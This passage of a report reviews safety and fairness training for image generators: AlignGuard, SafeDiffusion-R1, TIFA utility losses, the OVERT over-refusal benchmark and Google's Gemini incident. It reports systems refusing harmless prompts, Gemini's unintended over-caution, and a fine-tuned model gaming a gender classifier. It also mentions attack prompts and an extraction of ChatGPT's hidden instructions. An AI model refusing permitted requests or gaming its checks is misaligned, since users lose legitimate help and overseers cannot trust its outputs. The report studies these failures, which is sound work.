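They choose k₁ and k₂ so that Ŝ contains as little information as possible about A while staying close to S. The correction cut the correlation between attractiveness and the HPS v3 score from 0.33 to 0.09 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures that they had not used to set it. The correlation fell in all 20 combinations of image model and reward model that they tested. But the correction needs a reliable measure of the unwanted feature, and a lower correlation in the scores is only indirect evidence of how a model trained on them would behave.

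Fixing one bias can leave another untouched. ImageReward did best on attractiveness, and its raters were told to consider harm, yet in the noise experiment it turned 76 percent of non-White people White-presenting. An audit would have to cover each kind of bias and harm separately. It would also have to test the fine-tuned image model as well as the reward model's scores, because training can turn a gap that looks negligible in the scores into a large one in the images.

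## Can training be aimed at safety, and what does it cost harmless requests?

When a prompt asks for a picture of a murder, a reward for prompt fidelity scores the most faithful image highest. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) call this "a fundamental conflict between prompt fidelity and content safety". Leaving harmful prompts out of training doesn't solve the problem, because the model then never learns what to draw in response to them.

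Safety training has to favor a picture that follows the prompt less closely when the prompt is harmful, but not when it is harmless. Two methods try to do this with the tools of preference training. AlignGuard changes which picture is treated as better, while SafeDiffusion-R1 changes the text that the reward model compares the picture with.

### AlignGuard: pairs of safe and unsafe pictures

*AlignGuard*, which first appeared in December 2024 as SafetyDPO, applies direct preference optimisation to pairs of pictures, one harmful and one harmless. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built these pairs without human raters.

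The researchers started from 723 harmful concepts, such as "homicide", that a language model had listed under seven headings: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. Another language model wrote prompts describing scenes with these concepts, then rewrote each prompt to remove the concept and change as little else as possible. For example, a man bleeding on a kitchen floor might become a man resting on a kitchen floor. The image model they wanted to make safer then drew both scenes, and they treated the picture from the rewritten prompt as the preferred one. This gave them 23,690 pairs. They used 15,690 for training and the rest for testing.

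Training uses each pair twice:

L = D(S, U | u) + D(S, U | s).

Here D(w, l | c) is the loss for preferring picture w to picture l given prompt c. S and U are the safe and unsafe pictures, and s and u are the prompts that produced them. The first term trains the model to respond to the harmful prompt with the safe picture. The second trains it to keep responding to the harmless prompt with the matching picture, so that it doesn't learn to ignore prompts in general.

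The researchers measured the *unsafe output rate*, the share of test prompts that yield a picture classified as harmful. They used two classifiers: Q16, which flags many kinds of inappropriate picture, and NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts. The table shows the rate before and after training. People wrote the prompts in the last two collections, I2P and Unsafe Diffusion, and AlignGuard did not train on either.

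| Model | AlignGuard's own test prompts | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% → 7% | 36% → 11% | 52% → 16% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% → 12% | 35% → 12% | 55% → 17% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 49% → 9% | 31% → 8% | 47% → 11% |

Two design choices account for much of this. One is using a harmless scene as the preferred picture. Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so the researchers also tried visual equivalents of a refusal. The unsafe output rate on their own test prompts was 7 percent with the harmless scene, 16 percent with a warning sign over the unsafe picture, and 21 percent with a black image. A likely reason is that the harmless scene is nearly identical to the unsafe picture, so the model can learn exactly which details to change, whereas a black image differs from the unsafe picture everywhere.

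The other choice was to train a separate set of add-on weights for each category of harm. The researchers suspected that it is easier to learn one category at a time how to tell a harmless scene, such as a kitchen with knives in it, from a harmful one, such as a man threatening someone with a knife. They then merged the seven sets by keeping, for each unit in the add-on, the version from the category that most often produced the strongest response to a sample of 100 harmful prompts. The merged model's unsafe output rate was between 4 and 9 percent in every category, compared with 16 to 22 percent for a model with a single add-on trained on all categories at once.

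The labels are the weakest part of the method. Before training, only about half of the harmful test prompts led to a picture that the classifiers flagged. If the training pairs were similar, about half of the pictures labelled unsafe would have passed the same classifiers. The label describes the prompt rather than the picture, so the method relies on the pictures labelled unsafe being, on average, less safe than the ones they are paired with.

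In *DETONATE*, Kaippilly Mana, Borah and colleagues applied the same idea to prejudice. They assembled about 100,000 pairs of chosen and rejected pictures concerning race, gender and disability, using prompts from collections of hate speech and newer image models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Midjourney. These pairs address requests for hateful pictures more directly than they address stereotyping in response to harmless prompts, such as drawing every surgeon as a man when the prompt is "a surgeon".

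### SafeDiffusion-R1: moving the target of the reward

SafeDiffusion-R1, published in May 2026, trains the model with GRPO, a group-relative form of reinforcement learning, and needs no pairs of pictures. The reward scores come from HPS v2, which compares the embeddings of the picture and the prompt, as CLIP does.

Kumar and colleagues first define a direction that stands for safety. They take the embeddings of five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and of three unsafe ones, such as "pornographic material". If m₁ is the average of the safe embeddings and m₂ the average of the unsafe ones, the safety direction is

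v = (m₁ − m₂) / ‖m₁ − m₂‖.

A prompt with embedding z counts as unsafe if z · v is negative, meaning that it points away from safety. In that case, the program replaces z with

z′ = (z + αv) / ‖z + αv‖,

where α is the strength of the shift, and scores the picture against z′. The image model still receives the user's original prompt. Only the reward changes, so the model learns to respond to a harmful prompt with the kind of picture that suits a safer one.

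Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose the prompt's embedding is (−0.6, 0.8), the safety direction is (1, 0) and the strength is 1. The prompt points away from safety, so the program adds the two and gets (0.4, 0.8). Rescaled to length 1, this is (0.45, 0.89). The reward is the product of the picture's embedding with the prompt's:

| Picture | Embedding | Reward with the original prompt | Reward with the shifted prompt |
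|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and unsafe | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Safe, on the same theme | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.45 | 1.0 |

The shift reverses the order. The second coordinate, which represents everything about the prompt except its safety, stays large, so a picture of an unrelated safe subject would still score badly.

Kumar and colleagues set the strength to 0.5 in their experiments. In this example, that would move the prompt only to (−0.12, 0.99), and the unsafe picture would still score slightly higher, 0.87 against 0.83. A less explicit prompt, say (−0.3, 0.95), would cross to the safe side at the same strength. A higher strength works on more extreme prompts but also pulls the target further from what the user asked for, and the researchers found some risk of overcorrection at 0.8 and above.

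The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 nudity prompts and more than 7,100 harmless prompts on subjects such as counting and colours, then tested it on I2P. In the paper's headline results, inappropriate pictures fell from 48.9 to 18.07 percent and nudity detections fell from 646 to 15, but these two results come from different versions of the model. The second version penalises unsafe pictures without any safe phrases to aim for.

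| Measure on I2P | Original model | Main version | Version without safe phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate pictures | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |
| Nudity detections | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| Of these, breasts, genitals or buttocks | 304 | 4 | 3 |

The main version is clearly better. The two versions are almost equal on nudity once bare feet, bellies and armpits are excluded, which NudeNet counts and which make up most of the remaining detections. The main version was trained on nudity, but it also improved in other categories, though unevenly. Its rate of violent pictures fell from 46.3 to 17.3 percent, while its rate for harassment fell only from 37.5 to 25.1 percent.

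An experiment with a cruder reward shows why training needs a target as well as something to avoid. When the researchers rewarded pictures only for not matching harmful prompts, NudeNet found almost no nudity, but the pictures lost their structure and stopped resembling anything, because meaningless pictures also satisfied the reward.

Neither AlignGuard nor SafeDiffusion-R1 uses much human judgement about harm. In AlignGuard, language models chose the harmful concepts and wrote the prompts, and a fixed rule determined which picture was better. SafeDiffusion-R1 uses human rankings through HPS v2, but people ranked those pictures by appeal and by how well they matched the prompt. The safety criterion in SafeDiffusion-R1 comes from eight short phrases, and the chatbot Grok wrote the nudity prompts. The results are therefore good evidence that a developer can train for safety directly, but they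 only weakly support the idea that such training works because of human feedback.

Using HPS v2 could also introduce the racial and gender biases that researchers have found in HPS models. Kumar and colleagues measured harmful content, prompt fidelity and image quality, none of which would reveal a change in who appears in the images.

### Erasing concepts and filtering requests

Before these methods, most work on changing the model itself tried to erase particular concepts from its weights. ESD (2023) fine-tunes the model so that a word such as "nudity" pushes the noise estimate in the opposite direction from before. Later methods such as UCE, RECE and MACE make more targeted edits. Erasure needs only a list of words, but a long list damages the model. When Liu and colleagues tried to make ESD and UCE remove all 723 of AlignGuard's concepts, both methods collapsed. They then used only the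 seven category names. On AlignGuard's test prompts, 22 percent of ESD's outputs and 33 percent of UCE's were unsafe, compared with 7 percent of AlignGuard's. AlignGuard had the advantage of training on thousands of detailed prompts and pictures.

An outside test supports the ranking. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On I2P, 42.2 percent of the original model's pictures were harmful, compared with 26.7 percent after UCE, 21.5 percent after RECE and 13.7 percent after AlignGuard. ESD had almost no effect, at 42.0 percent, although it cut the I2P rate from 36 to 25 percent in the AlignGuard paper. Because results can differ this much between laboratories, small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

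Erasure also assumes that harm comes from single concepts. Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIDIER* that many hateful pictures combine two harmless things, such as a religious group and a weapon. Erasing either one would block many harmless pictures and might remove the group from the model's output entirely. Their system leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a graph of 49 concepts, mostly groups of people. Each concept has a neutral term that people chose and a list of documented stereotypes. When a prompt contains a stereotyped combination, the system replaces the whole phrase, so "a Muslim near explosives" becomes a Muslim person walking through an airport, while "a Muslim architect" stays as it is. The researchers report that this cut the toxicity of pictures by up to 64 percent. The system uses more explicit human judgement about harm than either training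 method.

Filters also leave the model unchanged. They block a prompt or a finished picture, and they are easier to update than a trained model. The main argument against relying on them is that anyone who downloads an open model can switch its filter off. Safety training that changes the model's weights is harder to undo, though there is evidence that later fine-tuning on harmless pictures can bring suppressed content back.

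A related approach rewrites the prompt. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, note that a system which reads only the prompt passes some innocent-looking prompts that lead to harmful pictures and changes some that would have been fine. In their system, a vision-language model looks at each picture, then either keeps it or revises the prompt and tries again. In an early version, up to three rounds of this left 31 percent of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 inappropriate, versus 38 percent for a rewriter that never saw the pictures. Both rates are high compared with those of the trained models, although the test prompts differed.

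### Losses that the usual scores miss

Papers on safety training usually report that results on harmless prompts get only slightly worse. AlignGuard, for instance, lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's CLIP score on everyday captions from 33.5 to 32.3 and raised its FID from 69.8 to 71.0. FID compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and a lower value means a closer match.

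Neither measure checks whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for. FID doesn't use the prompt. The CLIP score compares the picture and the prompt as wholes, and CLIP is poor at counting and at telling which colour belongs to which object. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tests safety methods with TIFA, a benchmark that breaks each prompt into questions. For "a small blue book sitting on a large red book", the questions might ask whether there is a blue book and whether it is on top of the red one. The benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. A vision-language model answers the questions from the generated picture, and the score is the percentage it gets right.

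The next table gives the scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and several methods for making it safer. DES, AdvUnlearn and SafeCLIP retrain the text encoder, the part of the model that turns prompts into embeddings. SLD steers the model as it generates an image. The researchers developed SAGE in response to their findings.

| Method | Unsafe output rate | CLIP score | TIFA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.6% | 26.5 | 76.3 |
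| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 23.9 | 63.1 |
| DES | 1.0% | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 26.4 | 75.4 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 23.8 | 62.6 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 26.0 | 74.8 |
| SafeCLIP | 38.1% | 22.3 | 60.1 |
| SLD | 59.8% | 25.5 | 73.9 |

The original model's unsafe output rates are high because four of the five test sets contain attacks, which are prompts optimised to get past safeguards. On the fifth set, which contains ordinary sexual prompts from I2P, the original model's rate was 34.3 percent, and both DES and SAGE reduced it to 1.2 percent.

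DES shows that the usual scores can mislead. Its FID was better than the original model's and its CLIP score was only one point lower, yet its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6. On questions about food, TIFA fell from 84.1 to 71.1, although the CLIP score for food prompts was about the same as for other subjects. AdvUnlearn, the safest method in the table, lost much more, with its counting score falling from 63.6 to 44.5 and its colour score from 79.9 to 64.6. A user who asked for three yellow birds would often get the wrong number or the wrong colour, with no sign that a safety measure was responsible.

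Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the prompt embeddings. A text encoder normally keeps "three dogs" near "two dogs" but far enough away for the image model to draw them differently. The researchers measured how widely a set of B harmless prompts is spread out:

S = (1/B) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²,

where zᵢ is the embedding of one prompt, scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the average of all of them. They then divided the value after safety training by the value before it. With only two prompts at right angles to each other, S is 0.5. If training pulls them together until they are 78 degrees apart, S falls to 0.4 and the ratio is 0.8. This is the ratio that they found for DES on the TIFA prompts. For AdvUnlearn it was 0.72.

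They also checked whether each prompt kept its neighbours. They listed the five prompts nearest to it before and after training, then divided the number of prompts in both lists by the number in either. If three of the five neighbours stay, the result is 3/7, or 0.43. In the DES model, the food prompts were among those that moved closest together and lost the most neighbours, and they had the largest drop in TIFA score. Across the benchmark's categories, the loss of score had a correlation of −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with the overlap of neighbours.

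Those correlations come from about a dozen categories in one model, so they can't establish the cause. The remedy is better evidence, since it changes the embeddings deliberately. SAGE adds two terms to the training goal of DES. The first is a penalty of

max(0, S₀ − S),

which applies only if the spread S falls below its original value S₀. The second rewards the encoder for keeping the pattern of similarities between each prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours. With the first term alone, the TIFA score rose from 71.6 to 74.5. With both, it was 75.4, less than one point below the original model's, and the average unsafe output rate was 1.2 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for DES.

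The useful and harmful parts of the encoder are closely connected, so the second term can bring the harm back. Some harmless prompts sit near the concept of nudity in the original embeddings, and the term preserves those neighbourhoods. In a smaller test, a plain version of the term left an average unsafe output rate of 4.3 percent, with 14 percent on one type of attack. The researchers reduced the average to 1.1 percent by first shifting the harmless embeddings toward "nudity" during training, then training the encoder to preserve the neighbourhoods under that shift.

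SAGE was less successful on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where its TIFA score was 75.7, compared with 79.1 for the original model, and its unsafe output rate was 12.2 percent. In the same test, AlignGuard had a TIFA score of 75.9 but an unsafe output rate of 36.5 percent. In its makers' own tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, that rate was 7 to 12 percent under four kinds of attack. The tests used different models and prompts, but the gap suggests that AlignGuard's protection against attackers depends heavily on the conditions.

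Most of the evidence on safety training comes from small open models that are several years old. SafeDiffusion-R1 and SAGE both used Stable Diffusion 1.4 for their main experiments, and Kaippilly Mana and colleagues still tested TIDIER on versions 1.5 and XL in November 2026. These models take little compute to train and make it easy to compare results with earlier work. For example, training AlignGuard's add-on for one category on version 1.5 takes about two hours on a single graphics processor. But Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored only 76 percent on the TIFA questions before any safety training, and it rarely gets the position of objects right. A current product that draws 20 objects correctly could lose more from crowded embeddings, or it may have enough capacity to absorb the change. Crowding in a CLIP text encoder is also weak evidence about a chat model that produces pictures directly.

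### Suppressing one harm can increase another

Developers usually want to prevent several kinds of harm at once, but in February 2026 Xiang and colleagues showed that listing them all can backfire. They used SLD, which doesn't retrain the model. At each denoising step, SLD compares the noise estimate for the user's prompt with the estimate for a list of harmful words, then pushes the picture away from the harmful words. The researchers changed the list and counted how many pictures were harmful.

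| Words to steer away from | Harmful pictures, sexual prompts | Harmful pictures, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Steering the model away from hate made the images it generated from sexual prompts more harmful than with no steering. Steering it away from all harm categories at once was far less effective against sexual content than targeting sexual content alone.

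Geometry explains both results. Suppose the direction away from sexual content is (1, 0) and the direction away from hate is (−0.5, 0.87), which is 120 degrees from it. A full step away from hate moves the picture half a step toward sexual content. If the program averages the two directions, it gets (0.25, 0.43), which keeps only a quarter of the original push away from sexual content. The researchers found that real directions sometimes oppose each other, and that the angles between them change from one denoising step to the next.

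At each step, the program compares the direction of the user's prompt with the direction of each category of harm and steers away only from the category that matches best. On I2P this reduced the share of harmful pictures from SLD from 12.7 to 10.2 percent, and on a second benchmark from 25.2 to 9.8 percent, with almost no change in image quality. It did better than having GPT-4o classify the prompt in advance, partly because that classification can't be updated as the picture develops.

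It is less clear whether trained models have the same problem. AlignGuard's results suggest they don't, since each of its seven add-ons reduced harm in all seven categories, and the one for hate reduced sexual pictures more than the one for sexual content did. AlignGuard shows the model a complete safe scene, which may remove several harms together, while SLD only pushes away from a word. But the version of SafeDiffusion-R1 without safe phrases, which trained against nudity, raised the rate of harassing pictures from 37.5 to 39.6 percent. This small increase could be chance, but it fits the idea that training a model away from one harm without a safe target may move it into another.

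### Harmless requests that look harmful

Safety measures are most likely to interfere with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. TIFA's prompts are mostly about everyday things, so they don't test for this. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collects 4,600 such requests in nine categories, including privacy, violence and self-harm. Examples include requests for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft and for James Bond's driving licence record.

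A language model wrote the prompts, mostly by adapting questions that chat models tend to refuse wrongly, and then removed any that seemed harmful. People who checked samples from each category agreed that more than 92 percent were harmless. The researchers kept only prompts that one model often refused, so the refusal rates measure how systems handle difficult cases, not how often an ordinary user gets a refusal. They also wrote a harmful counterpart for most of the prompts in a smaller test set.

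| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe result |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with a picture filter | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, through its developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

A safe result means either a refusal or a harmless picture. Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely generally refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across systems and broad categories of harm. The tradeoff is not fixed, though. DALL-E 3, used through its developer interface, was safer than FLUX1.1 Pro and refused about half as many harmless prompts. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a language model that reads the whole prompt, while FLUX relies on a picture filter that is strict about violence and nudity. FLUX refused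 86.5 percent of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3 percent of those about copyright.

Some refusals did not improve safety. In the category of illegal activities, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74 percent of the harmless prompts and 67 percent of the harmful ones. It refused to design a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes, but accepted a request to show people in a warehouse charting such routes on a map. Rewriting the harmless prompts in this category reduced refusals to 3 percent, but people judged that only 44 percent of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so many of the resulting images would not be what the user asked for.

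Safety training is likely to fail in that second way. OVERT measures refusals by finished systems with filters and leaves out models fine-tuned for safety. A model like AlignGuard's has learned to replace a harmful scene with a similar harmless one instead of refusing. A nurse who asks it for a drawing of a breast examination might get a clothed woman talking to a doctor. The nurse could mistake this for poor drawing, whereas after a refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere. Researchers could measure how often such substitutions happen by giving OVERT's prompts to safety-trained models and asking TIFA's kind of question about the resulting pictures.

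## Who should appear in a picture when the prompt does not say?

Safety training works on pictures that are harmful on their own. A classifier can flag a picture of a stabbing, and developers can train the model to draw something else. But no single picture of a male doctor is wrong, so the demographic bias that audits have found in image generators appears only across many pictures.

Rewards for single pictures handle such a pattern badly. Suppose a model draws women in a share w of its pictures of doctors, and a reward model gives every picture of a woman the score r_W and every picture of a man the score r_M. The average reward is

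w × r_W + (1 − w) × r_M.

If the two scores differ, the average is highest when w is 0 or 1. If they are equal, every mix has the same average, so no pair of scores makes an even mix better than all others. When training also penalizes drifting from the original model, a bonus for one group can produce a chosen mix, but the bonus needed depends on the prompt. Under the formula for ideal training, a prompt that starts with women in 10 percent of pictures needs a bonus of β ln 9, or about 2.2β, to reach half. A prompt that starts at 1 percent needs about 4.6β, and for "a nurse" the bonus would have to go to men.

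Raters also learn almost nothing about a model's tendencies from one picture of a doctor, and even four pictures are weak evidence. A model that draws men and women equally often will produce four people of the same gender one time in eight, while a model that draws men 90 percent of the time will do so two times in three. A rater would need several sets of four for the same prompt to tell these models apart, and preference datasets only record which picture a rater preferred. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that the resulting reward models can also favour some groups.

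### Which mix is the right one?

To correct a skew, a developer needs a *target distribution*, the mix of people that the pictures should show. One example is the prompt "a doctor". Women make up 39 percent of American doctors, but a 2023 Bloomberg analysis found them in only 7 percent of Stable Diffusion's pictures of doctors, according to Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026). The last two rows of the table use invented examples.

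| Target for "a doctor" | Women in 100 pictures |
|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion as Bloomberg found it) | 7 |
| Equal shares | 50 |
| Shares in the US workforce | 39 |
| Local shares, in a country where 70 percent of doctors are women | 70 |
| The user's choice, for a clinic where a quarter of the doctors are women | 25 |

A model that hit any one of these targets exactly would be biased by the standard of the others.

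Showing every group equally often requires no population statistics and treats no group as the normal case. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers and found that most used this standard, measuring how evenly a model's pictures represent different groups. One objection is that an even mix can mislead. In an article about the shortage of women in construction, pictures of half-female building crews would hide the problem. Equal shares also depend on how people are divided into groups. If White, Latino, Middle Eastern, Black, Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian people each count as a group, Black people should appear in 14 percent of pictures. If White, Latino and Middle Eastern people count as one group, and East Asian and Southeast Asian people as another, the figure is 25 percent.

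Pictures that match real-world shares are accurate as a set, and a company can defend them with official figures. Models miss this target too. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2023 study in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of the US workforce. The case against this target is that today's workforce partly reflects past exclusion, and pictures that copy it may help keep it that way. Copying the statistics for "a prisoner" could also strengthen an association between race and crime, and some prompts, such as "a happy person", have no statistics to copy.

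Using local demographic shares addresses the complaint that American figures are irrelevant to most of the world. A teacher in Nairobi who asks for a picture of a doctor probably expects someone who could work in a Kenyan hospital. But the same teacher may be preparing a lesson about Japan, so the user's location is only a clue to what the picture should show. And if a country keeps women out of a profession, pictures based on local shares would leave them out too.

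The last option is to let users decide. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system in which the user picks equal shares, American or global statistics, or a mix of their own. This makes the choice visible and suits people who know what they need. However, most people who want one picture of a doctor will not set a distribution, so the default still matters. The system's "demographically neutral" setting, for users who want no outside statistics, uses equal shares unless the user changes it. Users may also choose a mix that leaves out a group, whose members have no say.

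### Fine-tuning toward a target

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, showed how to train a model on the mix of groups across a batch of pictures instead of on each picture separately. In each round, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces a batch of pictures for a prompt such as "a photo of the face of a welder, a person". A classifier estimates the probability that each face belongs to each group. The program then assigns each face to a group so that the batch matches the target mix, choosing the assignment that requires the smallest change in the classifier's estimates.

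For example, suppose a batch has nine men and one woman and the target is an even split. A fair random process would not produce exactly five women every time, so the program draws many random sets of ten from the target, finds the best assignment for each and averages the results. If the pictures are ranked from most to least likely to show a woman, according to the classifier, the fourth should be a woman in 83 percent of these draws, the fifth in 62 percent and the sixth in 38 percent. With a confidence threshold of 80 percent, training would push the first four pictures toward women and the last four toward men, and ignore the middle two.

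The full loss has three parts:

L = L_align + λ₁ L_image + λ₂ L_face.

L_align is the average of −log h(y | x) over the confident cases, where h(y | x) is the classifier's probability that picture x shows its assigned group y. L_image penalises differences between the new picture and the one the original model makes from the same starting noise, with a weaker penalty on faces that need to change. L_face keeps the faces realistic by comparing them with photographs of real people.

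Shen and colleagues trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. They measured bias as the difference between two groups' shares of the pictures, averaged over all pairs of groups. With two genders, a bias of 0.67 means a split of about 83 to 17, and 0.16 means 58 to 42.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender bias | Race bias | Pictures of older people (about 39 and over) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 20% |
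| Trained for equal gender and race shares | 0.16 | 0.09 | 15% |
| Also trained for 25% older people | 0.15 | 0.09 | 25% |

The CLIP score, which measures how well the pictures matched the prompt, stayed about the same. The age column shows that the method can reach an unequal target. It also shows that correcting two attributes can skew a third, because older people became rarer until the researchers gave age its own target. Training for race alone also raised gender bias from 0.67 to 0.74. Developers therefore have to list every attribute that matters, because any they leave out may get worse.

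The classifier is another weak point. When the researchers fine-tuned the denoising network instead of the text encoder, the model got better at producing faces that the classifier counted as one gender and people saw as the other. This is reward hacking again, with a gender classifier in place of a reward model. Skin texture also got worse, so they recommend fine-tuning the text encoder. Even with that method, a version trained on occupations, sports and personal descriptions together seemed to produce more faces that blended male and female features.

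No one rated pictures for this training. People chose the target and the groups, and the classifiers learned from labelled photographs.

Newer methods leave the model's weights alone, so a developer can change the target without retraining. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) adds a small correction Δe to the prompt's embedding e₀:

e = e₀ + Δe.

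The program sets the correction early in denoising, when the overall picture takes shape. At later steps, it estimates the finished picture, uses CLIP to compare that estimate with a description of the desired group, and adjusts Δe. The researchers mainly aim for equal shares, but the method accepts any target. Because CLIP supplies the feedback, its learned associations about how members of a group look will shape the result.

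*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a method that needs no list of groups. The method finds clusters of similar pictures and steers the model toward a chosen balance between them, which can be unequal, such as 70 percent men. It also works on models that take no prompt. In one small demonstration, the number of men among eight faces rose from two to four.

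### Rewriting the user's prompt

Companies have mostly used the cheaper method of changing the prompt before it reaches the image model. To get an even gender split, a program can add "female" to half of the prompts for "a doctor" and "male" to the rest. *Who Defines Fairness?* uses a language model to turn one prompt into "a doctor with light skin", "a doctor with medium skin" and so on, in proportions the user chose.

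OpenAI introduced its first correction of this kind for DALL-E 2 in July 2022. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique that applied when a prompt mentioned a person but no race or gender, as in "firefighter". It was meant to reflect the diversity of the world's population. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This is evidence that people noticed a difference, but not of how large it was, since the ratio would be the same for a rise from 1 to 12 percent as for a rise from 8 to 96 percent. The evaluation also did not test whether the mix resembled the world's population.

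OpenAI's announcement did not explain the technique. Users soon noticed unrequested text in some pictures. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that coherent text rarely appears unless it is in the prompt. The unrequested text would fit a system that added words to prompts without showing them to users.

OpenAI was open about rewriting prompts for DALL-E 3. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that people in pictures from an early trial were mostly white, young and female. In response, OpenAI tuned the instructions ChatGPT follows when it expands a user's request, so that it would describe more varied people when the request didn't specify who to show. OpenAI scored several versions of the system on how closely they matched the behaviour it wanted, including whether ChatGPT added gender and race to the right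 prompts and in what proportions.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 60.8 |
| Tuned instructions | 64.0 |
| Tuned instructions, then a second rewrite by GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| Tuned instructions, then a second rewrite by a specially trained GPT-3.5 | 77.1 |

The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0, partly because a second rewrite would have made users wait longer. The deployed correction was much weaker than the best one the company had tested.

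The instructions themselves appear to have set equal shares as the target. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) reproduces an alleged leak in which ChatGPT had to "always include always DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person". *ChatGPT image bias* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, cites an account by Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben. They report that instructions Leben extracted in December 2023 gave different ancestries "EQUAL probability", and that this rule was gone a month later. A company can thus change who appears in millions of pictures by editing a sentence that users never see.

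OpenAI acknowledged from the start that rewriting a prompt can change its meaning, introduce new biases and conflict with what the user prefers. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that were not human. Added words can also affect people they were not meant to describe. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist beside him tended to look Asian too, although the prompt did not specify her ethnicity.

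The rewriting model can even introduce a stereotype. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined how OpenAI's system revised prompts about people from various countries doing everyday activities. The revised prompts averaged almost four sentences and frequently specified gender, race, ethnicity and age. For some activities, the system often added the word "traditional", which may help explain why DALL-E 3 showed some people in traditional clothing that nobody had requested.

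### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google launched an image generator in its Gemini app, which used the Imagen 2 model and could draw people. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people, Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports.

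Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president whose responsibilities included Google Search, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known failures of image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people, and that it wanted the feature to work for users worldwide. He argued that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably does not want people of only one ethnicity. But a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular culture or period, should get exactly that.

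Raghavan named two causes. The tuning meant to vary the people in Gemini's pictures did not account for prompts where variety was plainly wrong. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended, so it treated harmless prompts as sensitive and refused them. The first cause explains the soldiers, and the second could explain many of the refusals. Google said it had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any group.

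The first fault was to use one target mix for every prompt. A varied mix is a reasonable answer to "a person walking a dog", but "a German soldier in 1943" leaves little doubt about who should appear. Google made the correction to benefit society and users who rarely saw people like themselves, but for prompts like the second it overrode both the user's request and the historical record. It did not serve society well either, because showing a racially mixed German army conceals the racism of the regime it fought for.

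Google promised to improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before allowing pictures of people again, but gave no date. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable". According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024), he announced structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, including attempts to provoke failures. Raghavan's account is the best available on Google's intentions, but it is less useful to other developers because "tuning" could mean fine-tuning, prompt rewriting or both, and he did not describe how Google had tested the feature.

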